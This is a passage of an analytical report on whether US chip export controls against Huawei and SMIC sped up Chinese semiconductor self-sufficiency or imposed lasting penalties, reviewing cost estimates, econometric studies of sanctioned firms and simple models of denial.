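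If those costs averaged $45 billion a year, American companies would have sold Huawei $14.9 billion of goods and services a year at 33%, and $6.8 billion at 15%. The loss would be $8.1 billion a year, or about $32 billion over four years, close to Balbontin's total.

The report creates four scenarios by varying two assumptions. Huawei's sales either follow their actual path or grow at the average rate of Alphabet, Apple, Ericsson, Nokia and Microsoft. American suppliers either keep their 33% share or lose all of it by 2027 because China was already planning to do without them.

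The estimated loss depends heavily on the last assumption. If the American share would have fallen in a straight line from 33% in 2020 to zero in 2027 without the controls, it would have averaged about 21% in the four years that Balbontin studied. The gap with the assumed 15% would then be 6 percentage points instead of 18, and the loss in the example above would be about $11 billion. Balbontin's evidence that Huawei had been preparing to replace American technology since 2012 therefore weakens the claim that the controls cost American companies so much.

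The "operating costs" in this calculation also leave out most of what Huawei spends on making its products. Balbontin says the $11 billion Huawei spent on American suppliers in 2018 was over 36% of its operating costs, which puts those costs at about $30 billion. But Huawei had revenue of more than $100 billion and a profit of less than $10 billion that year, so its total costs were over $90 billion, and American supplies were closer to 12% of them. This doesn't make the $33 billion wrong, but "a third of Huawei's spending" exaggerates how much it depended on American companies.

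A bigger problem is that the estimate counts only sales to Huawei. When Huawei's phones disappeared from the shops, people bought other phones, many of them made by Apple or containing Qualcomm chips. Most Huawei phones had used HiSilicon processors, so Qualcomm may have gained more from Huawei's collapse than it lost. Subtracting such gains would lower the total, perhaps by a lot.

The estimate leaves out other losses. Analog Devices, an American chipmaker, warned in its 2020 annual report that the restrictions were leading customers to stockpile, switch suppliers and build up their own chip industries. Cisco said in 2019 that Chinese state-owned companies were no longer inviting it to bid for contracts. Nvidia's losses in China came mostly after 2024. The losses also fell unevenly, because Huawei accounted for 13% of revenue at the memory maker Micron and the radio chip maker Qorvo, but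 only 4% at Broadcom.

The $33 billion is a reasonable estimate of the sales to Huawei that American companies lost if Huawei would otherwise have kept buying from them, but not of what the sanctions cost the American chip industry as a whole. One of the growth scenarios also fits poorly with the report's title, *Backfire*. If, without the controls, Huawei would have grown as fast as the average of those five companies, the controls left it much smaller than it would have been.

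Balbontin's report recommends that more countries ban Huawei's network equipment, and that the United States impose export controls only with its allies. The Advantest case is better evidence for the second recommendation than the $33 billion figure.

### Huawei's own account

Huawei's leaders now say publicly that the sanctions helped. In June 2026 Xu Zhijun, one of the company's rotating chairmen, thanked the US government for enabling China's chip industry to "truly grow" (Udinmwen, 2026, *Huawei executive credits bans for accelerating domestic chip independence*). In August he said that Huawei had reached first place in China with Chinese chips and its own operating system, and compared this to changing an aircraft's engines in flight without losing height or speed (叶, 2026, *华为徐直军：鸿蒙终端设备将突破1亿*).

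That is a fair description of 2025 and 2026, when Huawei moved its whole range to HarmonyOS and gained market share, but it leaves out the collapse of 2021 and 2022.

In an interview that The New York Times published on 26 November 2026, Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder and chief executive, asked the reporters to pass on Huawei's thanks to Donald Trump, whose first administration imposed the sanctions. Ren said the sanctions had made Huawei "a company of our own country". According to Stan (2026), in *Huawei’s Ren Zhengfei on Trump*, Huawei executives call a gilded hallway at the headquarters the Trump Corridor.

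Huawei has several reasons to tell this story whether or not it is true. The story reassures customers who worry about depending on a sanctioned supplier and supports Huawei's case for more state money. It may also persuade American officials that further controls are pointless. The interview came out two days after the New York jury convicted Huawei, though Ren had given it in October.

Xu's less flattering statements are more useful, because Huawei gains nothing by exaggerating its weaknesses. In September 2026 Xu said that Ascend outsells Nvidia's chips in China, but also that Chinese AI chips are less powerful than imported ones and that Huawei can't make enough of them even for Chinese customers. Xu said the advantage of Chinese chips is that nobody abroad can cut off the supply. The sanctions created this reason for Chinese companies to buy Ascend, and it is a good one.

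### Sales abroad

Huawei's recovery has been largely confined to China. Customers outside China provided 41% of its revenue in 2019 and about 30% in 2025, including 18.3% from Europe, the Middle East and Africa, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei FY2025* (2026). Balbontin says foreign revenue declined by 7% between 2019 and 2024, but this is probably the average annual decline. Foreign customers' share fell from 41% to 29% over those years while total revenue hardly changed, which implies that foreign revenue fell by about 30% overall.

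Phones account for much of this recovery. Huawei shipped 12.2 million in China in the third quarter of 2026, about 4% of the roughly 300 million sold worldwide each quarter. That matches its entire world share at the end of 2024. Its Chinese sales are still running at less than a third of its 2019 worldwide total, even if that total includes only Huawei-brand phones.

Huawei recovered much more strongly in China than abroad because the loss of Google's apps did not affect Chinese buyers, while buyers in countries such as Germany and Mexico lost their usual way of getting apps. The move to HarmonyOS widened the gap between China and other markets. Developers now have to make a separate version of an app for it, and most have little reason to do so when few of their customers own a Huawei phone. HarmonyOS offers more than 460,000 apps and services, but in August 2026 Xu counted only about 100,000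 made specially for it.

Huawei held on to its network business, and its share of the world market is slightly higher than before the sanctions. More than 3.2 billion people outside China live in countries whose 5G networks use its equipment. In September 2025, nine US allies, including Spain and South Korea, still had it in their networks and had no plan to remove it completely. This is good evidence that the American campaign against Huawei's networks fell short, but that campaign was separate from the chip sanctions.

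Orders from state buyers also add to the worldwide figure. China Mobile, a state-owned carrier, said in 2021 that Huawei would supply 60% of its 5G stations and ZTE, another Chinese company, nearly 30%, with Ericsson and Nokia sharing the rest. Huawei could probably have won many of these orders in open competition, but its share is this large partly because its rivals have limited access.

Huawei's AI chips are still far from competing with Nvidia's abroad. The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that Huawei was exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. Later that month Xu said the company was supplying a few foreign customers but had no plans to expand abroad while it could not meet demand at home.

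Huawei plans to take HarmonyOS abroad, according to DIGITIMES's *Huawei targets 100 million HarmonyOS 6 devices, paving way for global expansion* (2026). There it will have to compete with phones that have Google's apps.

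## Studies of other sanctioned Chinese firms

Nobody can observe what Huawei would have done without the sanctions, but economists have compared some of the Chinese companies on the US Entity List with similar companies that are not on it. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) counts 1,097 Chinese companies and institutions on the list. The sanctioned companies generally shrank. Economists disagree about whether they also became more innovative, and the largest measured gains in innovation come from a study of an older and narrower US rule.

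### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that companies filed an average of 10 patents a year each before being added to the Entity List and 15 afterwards. The extra 5 may have nothing to do with the sanctions, because Chinese companies in general were filing more patents. A researcher therefore looks at similar companies that stayed off the list and finds that their average rose from 8 to 14.

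| Patents per company per year | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctioned companies | 10 | 15 | +5 |
| Similar companies without sanctions | 8 | 14 | +6 |
| Estimated effect of the sanctions | | | −1 |

The researcher assumes that without the sanctions, the sanctioned companies would also have added 6 patents, reaching 16. They reached only 15, so the estimated effect is a loss of one patent a year, even though they were filing more patents than ever.

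The weak point is the assumption that both groups would have grown by the same amount without the sanctions. Researchers can check whether the two groups grew in parallel before the sanctions, but not whether they would have continued to. The US government tends to sanction companies that are strong in sensitive technologies, and these may have been about to grow faster than the others. If they would have added 9 patents without the sanctions, the true loss is 4.

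Researchers often match each sanctioned company with unsanctioned companies of similar size, industry and research history. They also have to allow for companies joining the list in different years. Older versions of the method could use companies sanctioned early as a comparison for those sanctioned later, which distorts the result if the effect of sanctions changes over time. Newer versions compare sanctioned companies only with those that are not yet on the list or never join it.

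### The 2007 rule on military end use

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in June 2007. The rule required exporters to get a licence to send China certain goods with both civilian and military uses if they knew, or should have known, that the buyer would use them for military purposes.

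The rule provides an unusually good comparison group because a 2006 draft covered 77 categories of goods, 18 of which the Bureau dropped after a review. The four economists used data for 2000 to 2013 to compare Chinese companies that had imported goods in any of the remaining 59 categories with companies that had imported only from the dropped 18.

Compared with the second group, the affected companies' imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell 89.5%. Their imports of those goods from the whole world fell 55.4%, so suppliers in other countries replaced only part of the lost supply. Research spending rose 49.1% and patent applications 41.3%, while sales fell 3.4%. Private companies accounted for most of the response, although the sample contained too few state-owned companies to say much about them.

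When Liu and colleagues matched companies one to one by industry, size and past research, the rise in patents remained, but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant. The Bureau chose which 18 categories to drop based partly on how useful they were to the military and whether other countries sold them. Electrical machinery, including semiconductors, made up a large part of the controlled goods, while optical and surgical instruments were prominent among the dropped ones. Chinese electronics companies may have been about to spend more on research even without the controls, though the two groups' patenting had moved in parallel before 2007.

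The study also covers 1,321 Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods. Their patent applications in related technologies rose by 361%, but only from about two a year per 100 suppliers to about nine. Their other patent applications did not rise significantly, which suggests that the suppliers were deliberately trying to replace the American goods.

The tax records that show who supplied whom begin only in 2014, and the study applies those links to earlier years. A company that started making the controlled goods because of the rule would therefore appear as an existing supplier, which may exaggerate the effect. Still, the study is some of the best evidence that export controls can speed up work on the goods they restrict.

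### Companies on the Entity List

The Entity List is much harsher than the 2007 rule, since it covers nearly everything a company buys from the United States. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), found that the list reduced innovation. The researchers identified 182 sanctioned companies in a worldwide patent database and estimated the effect for those added to the list between 2013 and 2019. They matched each of these with a company in the same sector that had a similar patent history.

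The sanctioned companies filed 9.9% fewer patents than they otherwise would have. The fall was 14.0% after adjusting for quality, which the paper measures by citations from later patents within three years. They also filed fewer patents abroad, but this is weaker evidence of lost innovation because a company that loses its foreign customers has less reason to protect its inventions there.

Cao and colleagues traced the whole decline to companies that had worked with inventors in the United States. Those that hadn't filed no fewer patents, and by some estimates filed more. Sanctioned companies partly replaced their American partners with inventors from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and other advanced Asian economies. Companies that already had many patents saw smaller declines. These results suggest that losing contact with American engineers can matter as much as losing American goods.

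Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no clear change in research spending among sanctioned Chinese companies. They used data from 2015 to 2022 on manufacturing and information technology companies whose shares trade in Shanghai or Shenzhen, and matched sanctioned companies with unsanctioned ones that had similar productivity, capital per worker, state ownership and subsidies. In the year a company joined the sanctions list, its total assets were about 6% lower than they would otherwise have been, and its government subsidies were about 23% higher. The fall in assets is less certain because it disappeared under a second method.

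These findings may explain some of the gains that other researchers report. Many studies measure research spending as a percentage of assets. If a company has assets of 1,000 million yuan and spends 50 million on research, its ratio is 5%. If its assets fall to 940 million and its research budget stays the same, the ratio rises to 5.3%, and the company appears more innovative because it shrank. Similarly, Huawei's research spending rose as a share of revenue in 2021, when its revenue fell sharply.

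Hayakawa and Yang followed companies for only a year after the listing, which is a short time for research plans to change. They also counted every company in a sanctioned group as sanctioned, including sister companies that could still legally buy American goods. Including those companies would dilute any effect on the ones that lost their suppliers.

Other studies found that sanctions increased innovation. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) examined much the same population, publicly traded Chinese companies from 2017 to 2022, and found that sanctioned companies increased both research and patent applications. The increases were mainly among companies facing strong competition and high costs. *Export controls and innovation performance* (Anwar, Hu and colleagues, 2024) matched sanctioned companies with others and also found a positive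 effect.

Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa of MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, studied company accounts from 2012 to 2024. Sanctioned companies' revenue fell by 58%, total assets by 36% and employment by 33% compared with similar companies that were not sanctioned. Revenue was 35% lower after one year and 82% lower after five, though the five-year figure includes only companies sanctioned before 2020. The sanctions had no significant effect on profit or on solvency, the ability to pay debts.

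An export control restricts what a company buys, so such a large fall in its sales needs explaining. Albertson and colleagues suggest that the companies' products got worse without American parts, that customers saw them as risky, or that they couldn't make enough to fill their orders. Huawei had at least the first and third of these problems when it lost TSMC.

The estimates rest on 149 of the 1,227 Chinese names on the list, because the rest had too little data. The study needed at least three years of accounts after a listing, so it left out companies that failed quickly. That makes the sanctions look less harmful than they were, and is one reason the study would find no effect on solvency. But a sanctioned company may move its business into a new company with a different name, which would appear in the accounts as a collapse in sales. The study can't measure how often that happened, so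 the 58% may be too high or too low. The direction of the effect is easier to accept because the fall was so large and persistent.

### Suppliers in China and the United States

*Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a 2025 conference poster, measured how suppliers' share prices moved when the US added one of their Chinese customers to the Entity List. After adjusting for market-wide movements, Chinese suppliers' shares gained 3.48% and American suppliers' shares lost 2.93%. Investors evidently expected Chinese companies to take over some of the American orders, but share prices don't show whether those companies could make equally good parts.

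*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, covers 156 publicly traded American companies with Chinese customers that the US government had put on the Entity List or one of two similar lists. The suppliers' shares lost 2.5% relative to the market in the 20 trading days after the government announced the listing, an average of $857 million per supplier and about $130 billion in total.

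The $130 billion is a loss of market value, which reflects the profits investors expect over many years. It can't be compared directly with Balbontin's $33 billion of lost sales to Huawei, or with the $77 billion that *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) calculates for the first year of a hypothetical complete break in the chip trade.

Over the next three years, the suppliers' revenue was also 8.6% lower and their workforce 7.1% smaller than those of American companies in the same industry and size group that exported to other Chinese customers. They did not cut investment significantly. They also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, possibly because they feared these customers would pass the goods on to listed companies, and did not find new customers elsewhere to replace them.

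The 8.6% probably overstates the loss to American industry as a whole because, as with Balbontin's estimate, some of the lost business probably went to other American companies. For example, the comparison group may include Xiaomi's American suppliers. A phone sale that Huawei lost to Xiaomi would then widen the gap by hurting Huawei's suppliers and helping companies in the comparison group.

Crosignani and colleagues also found that sanctioned Chinese companies ended relationships with American suppliers and started new ones with Chinese suppliers, and that their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Suppliers from other countries earned more revenue after their customers were sanctioned, most clearly those based in countries allied with the United States. Huawei's switch from Teradyne to the Japanese company Advantest fits this pattern.

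However, the number of suppliers does not measure the quality of their products. A sanctioned company that replaces one American maker of etching machines with one Chinese maker has the same number of suppliers, even if the Chinese machines ruin twice as many wafers.

Marco Macchiavelli, one of the four economists, has also argued publicly that the controls hurt American companies' profits. CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?* agrees but argues that the companies' relative position matters more than their lost sales. On this view, the greater danger is that foreign competitors supply China instead and help it catch up. The New York study suggests that foreign competitors were already doing this, so the argument supports controls shared with allies better than those the United States imposed alone.

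### Why the results conflict

The table sets out the studies that measured innovation most directly.

| Study | Restriction | Period | Research spending | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2007 rule on certain goods | 2000–2013 | Up 49% | Up 41% |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List | Listings of 2013–2019 | Not measured | Down 10%, or 14% adjusted for quality |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Entity List | 2015–2022 | No clear change | Not measured |
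| Zhang and colleagues | Entity List | 2017–2022 | Up | Up |

The findings conflict partly because some rules were more restrictive than others. A company affected by the 2007 rule lost some imports but could still buy most other American goods. Its sales hardly fell, so it had both a reason to do more research and the money to pay for it. A company on the Entity List has an even stronger reason, but it may have lost a third of its revenue within a year. Subsidies can fill that gap, and Hayakawa and Yang found that subsidies went mainly to the companies under the strictest licensing terms.

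The studies also cover different periods. Liu and colleagues could follow companies for six years after the rule, long enough for new research to produce patents, while many companies on the Entity List were added after 2018. The Chinese government was also more involved by then. Private companies led the response in the years after 2007, but *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* credits state-owned companies with most of the gains among suppliers and competitors of Entity List companies.

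The comparison group is the hardest problem, because sanctions may also change the behaviour of companies that are not on the list. In the example at the start of this section, the companies without sanctions went from 8 patents to 14. They might have reached only 11 if no company had been sanctioned, and filed the other 3 because they feared being next. In that case, with the same gain of 3, the sanctioned companies would have gone from 10 to 13 without sanctions, instead of to 15. The sanctions would have raised patenting by 2 in the sanctioned group and by 3 in the other, but the study's estimate would still be a loss of 1.

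Hayakawa and Yang say they may have found no change in research because the sanctions also led unsanctioned Chinese companies to do more of it. A study that compares the two groups could therefore miss a backfire. But sanctions may also reduce research at unsanctioned companies. Cao and colleagues found that patents fell slightly among unsanctioned Chinese companies in the same fields as sanctioned ones. Patents rose modestly only in the fields that supply knowledge to the sanctioned ones, which is consistent with the gains among suppliers after 2007.

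Finally, the studies count different kinds of patents. China grants "utility models" for minor inventions as well as full invention patents. Liu and colleagues included both in their main figure, though they found that granted invention patents rose too. Cao and colleagues counted only invention patents and adjusted for citations.

Chinese patent counts are a poor guide to innovation. CSIS's *Are Patents Indicative of Chinese Innovation?* explains that a national strategy for 2011 to 2020 called for incentives to file patents at home, and that many of the resulting patents covered small changes to existing designs. *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation* (Boeing, Brandt and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese patents have become narrower and less innovative over time. China IPR's *Using and Misusing Chinese Patent Data* (2026) notes that patent counts also reflect companies' export plans and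 the design of the patent system.

A general decline in patent quality would affect both sanctioned and unsanctioned companies, so it would mostly cancel out in a difference-in-differences study. The results are misleading only if sanctioned companies had a particular reason to file weak patents. They may have had one, since a company that receives 23% more in subsidies has to show results. The quality-adjusted fall that Cao and colleagues found therefore deserves more weight than a simple rise in applications. However, their study covers only listings up to 2019, before the chip rules of 2020 and 2022.

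### What the averages say about Huawei and SMIC

Huawei is very different from the average company in these studies. The sanctioned companies whose accounts Albertson and colleagues examined had average revenue of about 700 million yuan before they were sanctioned. Huawei's revenue in 2018 was 721 billion yuan, about a thousand times as much. Studies of publicly traded companies also exclude Huawei, because its shares don't trade on any exchange.

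Huawei's early losses look fairly typical of sanctioned companies, with revenue down by more than a quarter in 2021, but its recovery looks unusual. Its revenue in 2024 was about a fifth higher than in 2018, while the average sanctioned company was still falling further behind its peers after five years. These figures are not strictly comparable, because Huawei's compares the company only with its own past, and similar companies may have grown faster. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that few companies could repeat Huawei's recovery.

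SMIC has no good comparison group. Since October 2022, American rules have restricted every factory in China that makes advanced logic chips, so no unsanctioned Chinese company is trying to make 7 nm chips in quantity. Chinese factories that make older chips face different problems, and foreign factories can buy EUV machines. Huawei's phone business can at least be compared with Honor, which started with similar products and escaped the sanctions.

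Patents are also a poor measure of a chip factory's progress. SMIC might raise its yield by adjusting etching times or cleaning its machines more often, and it would have good reason to keep such changes secret instead of patenting them. Conversely, a company can file hundreds of patents on EUV light sources without ever building a machine that prints chips.

Revenue has a different flaw as a measure of the sanctions' effect, because it includes sales of products made with parts that got past the sanctions. Huawei's AI chip sales grew strongly in 2024 and 2025, and a study of its accounts would have counted this as a recovery from the sanctions, even though TSMC had made most of the dies.

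The studies are more informative about the companies that supply Huawei and SMIC. The figures on Chinese toolmakers' market share only compare it before and after the controls, but the research on the 2007 rule has a comparison group. It found that Chinese suppliers of restricted goods shifted their research towards those goods, which makes it more believable that the later controls pushed Chinese toolmakers in the same direction. It is much weaker evidence of how far the toolmakers got, because nine patents a year from 100 suppliers is a far smaller achievement than building a lithography machine that a factory can rely on.

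## Comparing the cases for acceleration and lasting penalty

The table compares six cases from the Huawei episode. In each, China found at least a partial replacement for what it had lost but is still worse off in some way than a buyer with free access to foreign suppliers.

| Case | What China lost | What it could already do | Leakage | Replacement | Time taken | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
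| Phone processors | TSMC's chips for Huawei, September 2020 | SMIC sold 14 nm chips | Stockpiles, licensed 4G chips | SMIC's 7 nm Kirin chips | 3 years | 5–6 years behind TSMC |
| SMIC's 7 nm process | EUV machines from 2019, some other tools from December 2020 | 14 nm production, 7 nm in development | Licences for up to $42 billion of sales in six months | Multipatterning on foreign DUV machines | 2–3 years | More steps per wafer, probably lower yield |
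| Denser processes | EUV, then the better DUV machines from 2023–24 | 7 nm production | Machines bought before the deadlines | N+3 and stacked dies | About 2 years for N+3 | Half of TSMC's density, EUV still a prototype |
| Ascend logic dies | TSMC's production for Huawei, September 2020 | Chip design, but no 7 nm factory | At least 2 million TSMC dies | SMIC dies in the Ascend 950 | More than 5 years | Nvidia's chips about 7 times as fast |
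| HBM | Foreign HBM, December 2024 | Ordinary DRAM | About 13 million stacks, then smuggling | Slower memory, CXMT's first HBM | 2 years so far | 20–30% yield at CXMT, about 70% at SK Hynix |
| Huawei's business | American parts and Google's apps, May 2019 | Phones, networks, an operating system in development | Licences, the last until 2025 | HarmonyOS, Chinese components | 5 years to get back near 2020 revenue | Weak phone sales abroad |

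Huawei and SMIC moved fastest where they could repeat what foreign companies had already done with machines China could buy. TSMC had already made 7 nm chips on DUV machines, so SMIC knew the method worked. HarmonyOS needed no foreign machines. EUV is the opposite case, because China can't buy the machines. HBM falls in between, because CXMT has the tools but its engineers still have to learn a process that its rivals have practised for much longer.

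Leakage can make a company seem to have replaced a supplier sooner than it did. SMIC took over volume production of Huawei's AI chips from TSMC only with the Ascend 950 in 2026, although Huawei seemed to have made the switch by 2024.

### The argument for backfire

*The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro, 2026) gives one of the fullest versions of the argument. Castro is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which also published Balbontin's report. Castro accepts that the controls delayed Chinese projects and forced companies to use weaker technology. But Chinese companies that once preferred American chips now design their products for Chinese ones, and Castro expects the United States to face a stronger competitor as a result.

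The argument depends on four claims:

1. Chinese capability rose after the denial.
2. It would have risen more slowly without the denial.
3. The gains outweigh the losses.
4. The gap to the leaders is narrowing as a result.

### Did Chinese capability rise?

Few people dispute that China's chip industry has advanced under US sanctions. The most advanced chips SMIC sold in 2019 were 14 nm, and it now mass-produces chips on a process denser than its first two 7 nm processes. Other companies have grown alongside Huawei. According to CSIS, at least nine Chinese AI chipmakers have shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 chips, and Alibaba has reportedly delivered over 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E.

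The best objection to the acceleration case is that much of the popular evidence for it doesn't measure the effect of the sanctions. HSToday's *The Semiconductor Sanction Paradox* relies on the Mate 60 Pro and DeepSeek's AI models, but SMIC could make 7 nm chips before the October 2022 rules, and DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia chips. *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties* (Klement, 2026) cites a European Commission study showing that China's share of the world chip industry rose by 18% between 2017 and 2023. Older kinds of chip, which American rules have mostly not restricted, probably account for most of that growth. According to CSIS, Chinese capacity for them grew four times faster than world demand between 2014 and 2025.

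Capability rose even with these excluded, and SMIC does make the dies for the Ascend 950 and the Kirin 9030. The rise is smaller, though, and came later than commentators in 2023 and 2024 thought.

### Would it have risen more slowly without the sanctions?

China was working towards most of these capabilities before 2019. In 2014 the government set up a national investment fund for chips, and in 2015 it published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that named chips as a priority. CXMT was founded in 2016. Huawei had been preparing for American restrictions since 2012, according to Balbontin, and began work on parts of HarmonyOS in about 2014. SMIC was developing both of its 7 nm processes by March 2020, nine months before the United States put it on the Entity List.

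Huawei's early preparations support both sides. The company was already moving away from American suppliers, but it was doing so because it feared sanctions. A comparison that starts in 2019 misses any acceleration caused by the threat alone.

Supporters of the acceleration argument can reasonably reply that China had money and plans before 2019 but lacked willing customers until the controls made foreign suppliers look unreliable.

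The market share of Chinese toolmakers gives a rough test of acceleration. They had 10–15% of their home market before the controls tightened. A generous estimate of their earlier growth, from zero in 2014 to 15% in 2021, is about two percentage points a year. At that pace they would have had about 21% in 2024 and 24% in 2025. They actually had 25% and 35%, about 4 and 11 points more.

That is decent evidence of acceleration, though a straight line may be the wrong baseline. Chinese industries can grow much faster than that without sanctions, as Allen's examples of solar cells and electric cars show. The government was also ordering companies to switch, and in 2024 it reportedly told telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. It might have done so without sanctions, since it had given many state bodies a similar instruction about foreign technology before the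 2020 rules.

The reply about customers is weaker for SMIC, which gained Huawei's orders but lost access to EUV machines. More orders can't make up for that loss at the most advanced processes. SMIC probably has more experience making 7 nm chips than it would have had without the sanctions, but worse technology.

If sanctions sped up Chinese chipmaking, selling American chips again should slow it down. Washington tried this with the H20 and the H200, but the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying them. Castro takes this as proof of how thoroughly the controls changed Chinese thinking, but it is equally consistent with the government having made up its mind years earlier. Either way, China's response suggests that lifting controls now would not undo much. Emily Harding of CSIS said in November 2026 that some policymakers felt misled by the argument that chip sales would hold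 back China's own industry, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026).

Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, reported on a study that supported the case for acceleration, finding that Chinese companies had benefited from the restrictions. The six cases support this for some chokepoints. Huawei no longer depends on Android, or on American suppliers for thousands of components, and Chinese toolmakers have gained ground in etching and deposition. But EUV lithography and HBM, the chokepoints that matter most for AI chips, remain.

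Counting a chokepoint that China has overcome as a gain is also misleading when the sanctions created it. Huawei had no shortage of 5G phone processors until US restrictions caused one in 2020. SMIC partly solved the problem three years later, which left Huawei better protected against another cut-off but with worse processors than TSMC would have sold it.

The evidence that the sanctions sped up China's progress is strong for HarmonyOS, fairly good for components and for the tools used to make older chips, and weak for the 7 nm process. The sanctions probably slowed China down at the most advanced processes.

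### Leaks and late enforcement

Some analysts blame China's progress on gaps in the controls, which they think would have worked if the United States had actually cut off supply. They have many examples, including SMIC's licences, the faulty lithography formula, Sophgo's orders and Samsung's last-minute HBM shipments.

Enforcement has not been consistent since then. From 2018 to 2024 the Commerce Department added names to the Entity List every 35 days on average, but it added none between October 2025 and late June 2026, the longest gap since 2008, according to CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026). Sanders, an analyst quoted in The Cipher Brief, thinks the United States could cut chip smuggling to negligible levels by requiring technology that verifies each chip's location. Sanders also argues that the controls greatly hinder Chinese AI development even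 with today's smuggling.

A leaked American etching machine adds to SMIC's production capacity for years, while a leaked TSMC die adds to Huawei's output of Ascend chips only once and fills an order that SMIC would otherwise have had to learn to fill. If the United States had stopped the Sophgo orders in 2023, Huawei would have had far fewer AI chips in 2024, but SMIC might have improved faster at making them.

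If leaks in the sanctions explained most of China's progress, Huawei should have struggled whenever one closed. It did struggle in AI chips, where it had to turn to slower memory as its foreign HBM ran down. But it went on to lead the Chinese phone market after losing Qualcomm's chips. Weak enforcement is therefore a convincing explanation for China's progress in AI chips, but much less so in phones.

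### Do the gains outweigh the losses?

China's losses are easier to count. Huawei lost years of revenue, and its output of AI computing power is a small fraction of Nvidia's. Some of the other losses cited are doubtful. CSIS points out that China's chip output fell 9.8% in 2022, the first fall in several years, but the broad controls began only in October, so they can't explain most of that year's decline.

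China's main gain from the sanctions is security of supply. Nobody has put a credible price on it, but Chinese officials evidently value it more than an outside economist would, since they have been willing to turn away better American chips to protect it. On the volume, cost and performance of AI chips, however, China is clearly worse off than if it could still buy from Nvidia and TSMC.

American companies have lost sales, but those sales did not necessarily go to China. Long models a complete break in the chip trade, in which mainland Chinese companies would gain only $9 billion of the sales that American companies lose in the first year. Most would go to US allies and partners, with South Korean companies gaining $21 billion, European ones $15 billion, Taiwanese ones $14 billion and Japanese ones $12 billion. The lost sales hurt the American industry, but they are weak evidence that the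 controls strengthened China.

In an August 2026 survey by the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies, 82% of members with stalled licence applications said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order, according to *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026). These companies want faster licences, and the other supplier may have a worse product. The finding is still a fair warning about goods that many countries make, but not about EUV machines.

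An article on the legal website Lawfare argues that lost sales could also cut the research that keeps American companies ahead, and proposes tax credits for the companies that controls hurt. There is little evidence of this damage so far. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a 2024 CSIS study of thirty firms that found no harm to innovation, although two years of data is not much for an industry that plans a decade ahead.

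The United States could also lose its leverage. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warned that restricting chips gives China a stronger reason to build a separate supply chain, which would eventually make it harder to govern AI by controlling computing power. This may be the most serious long-term drawback of the sanctions, but most of it has yet to happen. The restriction on EUV machines still works seven years after the Dutch government blocked SMIC's first one.

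### Formal models of denial

Economists and engineers have modelled when export controls should backfire. In a 2026 model by Yoon, Oh and colleagues, controls that are too strict can speed up the rival's own innovation, while controls that are too loose let the rival get around them indefinitely. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, summarises this result and adds that the best controls in the model combine carefully judged enforcement with manageable compliance costs for companies.

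A simplified example shows how strict sanctions can backfire. Suppose Chinese phone makers want 10 million chips a year, each worth $100 to them, and a foreign chip costs $50. A Chinese factory could make the chips for $80 each, plus fixed costs of $120 million a year. The phone makers gain $20 on every domestic chip before fixed costs, so the factory is worth building only if they need more than 6 million chips a year from it.

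| Foreign chips that get through | Shortage | Gain from domestic chips | Is the factory worth building? | Total chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | None | None | No | 10 million |
| 5 million | 5 million | $100 million | No | 5 million |
| 3 million | 7 million | $140 million | Yes | 10 million |

Tightening the cap on foreign chips from 5 million to 3 million doubles the number of chips China ends up with, to 10 million. But those chips cost $830 million, including the factory's fixed costs, instead of the $500 million China would have paid without controls. The stricter policy backfires compared with the looser one, and it still imposes a lasting penalty on China compared with free trade. Analysts who disagree about whether the controls backfired are sometimes making these two different comparisons.

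The result changes if the controls also cover machines. Suppose the factory can get only enough equipment to make 1 million chips. It would then lose $100 million a year, so it would need a subsidy to exist. Even with the subsidy, China would have 4 million chips, fewer than under the looser controls. Huawei is in a similar position with AI chips, since shortages of equipment and memory limit its output however much it is willing to spend.

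The threshold may also matter less in China than in a model based on profit. The Chinese government was paying for chip factories before the sanctions and has kept paying for unprofitable ones. If it would build factories even without a shortage, tighter controls would do less to speed up construction.

*A Model of the Chip War* (Park 2021) finds a worse outcome for the country imposing the sanction. In the model, cutting off a chokepoint raises the reward for anyone else who can supply the good, so less productive companies enter the market. Unless almost all existing and new suppliers cooperate, the sanction helps foreign companies and hurts domestic ones. Advantest's gains at Teradyne's expense fit this result, as do Besi's growing sales to China. Five years after the paper, though, no new company is selling EUV machines, which are so expensive and difficult to make that entry is much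 slower than in a typical market.

Nordqvist (2026), in *Export controls work differently when trading partners act together*, describes a working paper by Jingting Fan, Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão, who combined American licensing data with a model of world trade. They estimate that coordinated controls cut the target's imports substantially more than American controls alone. Chinese companies had also weakened the 2007 rule by replacing part of what they lost with goods from other countries.

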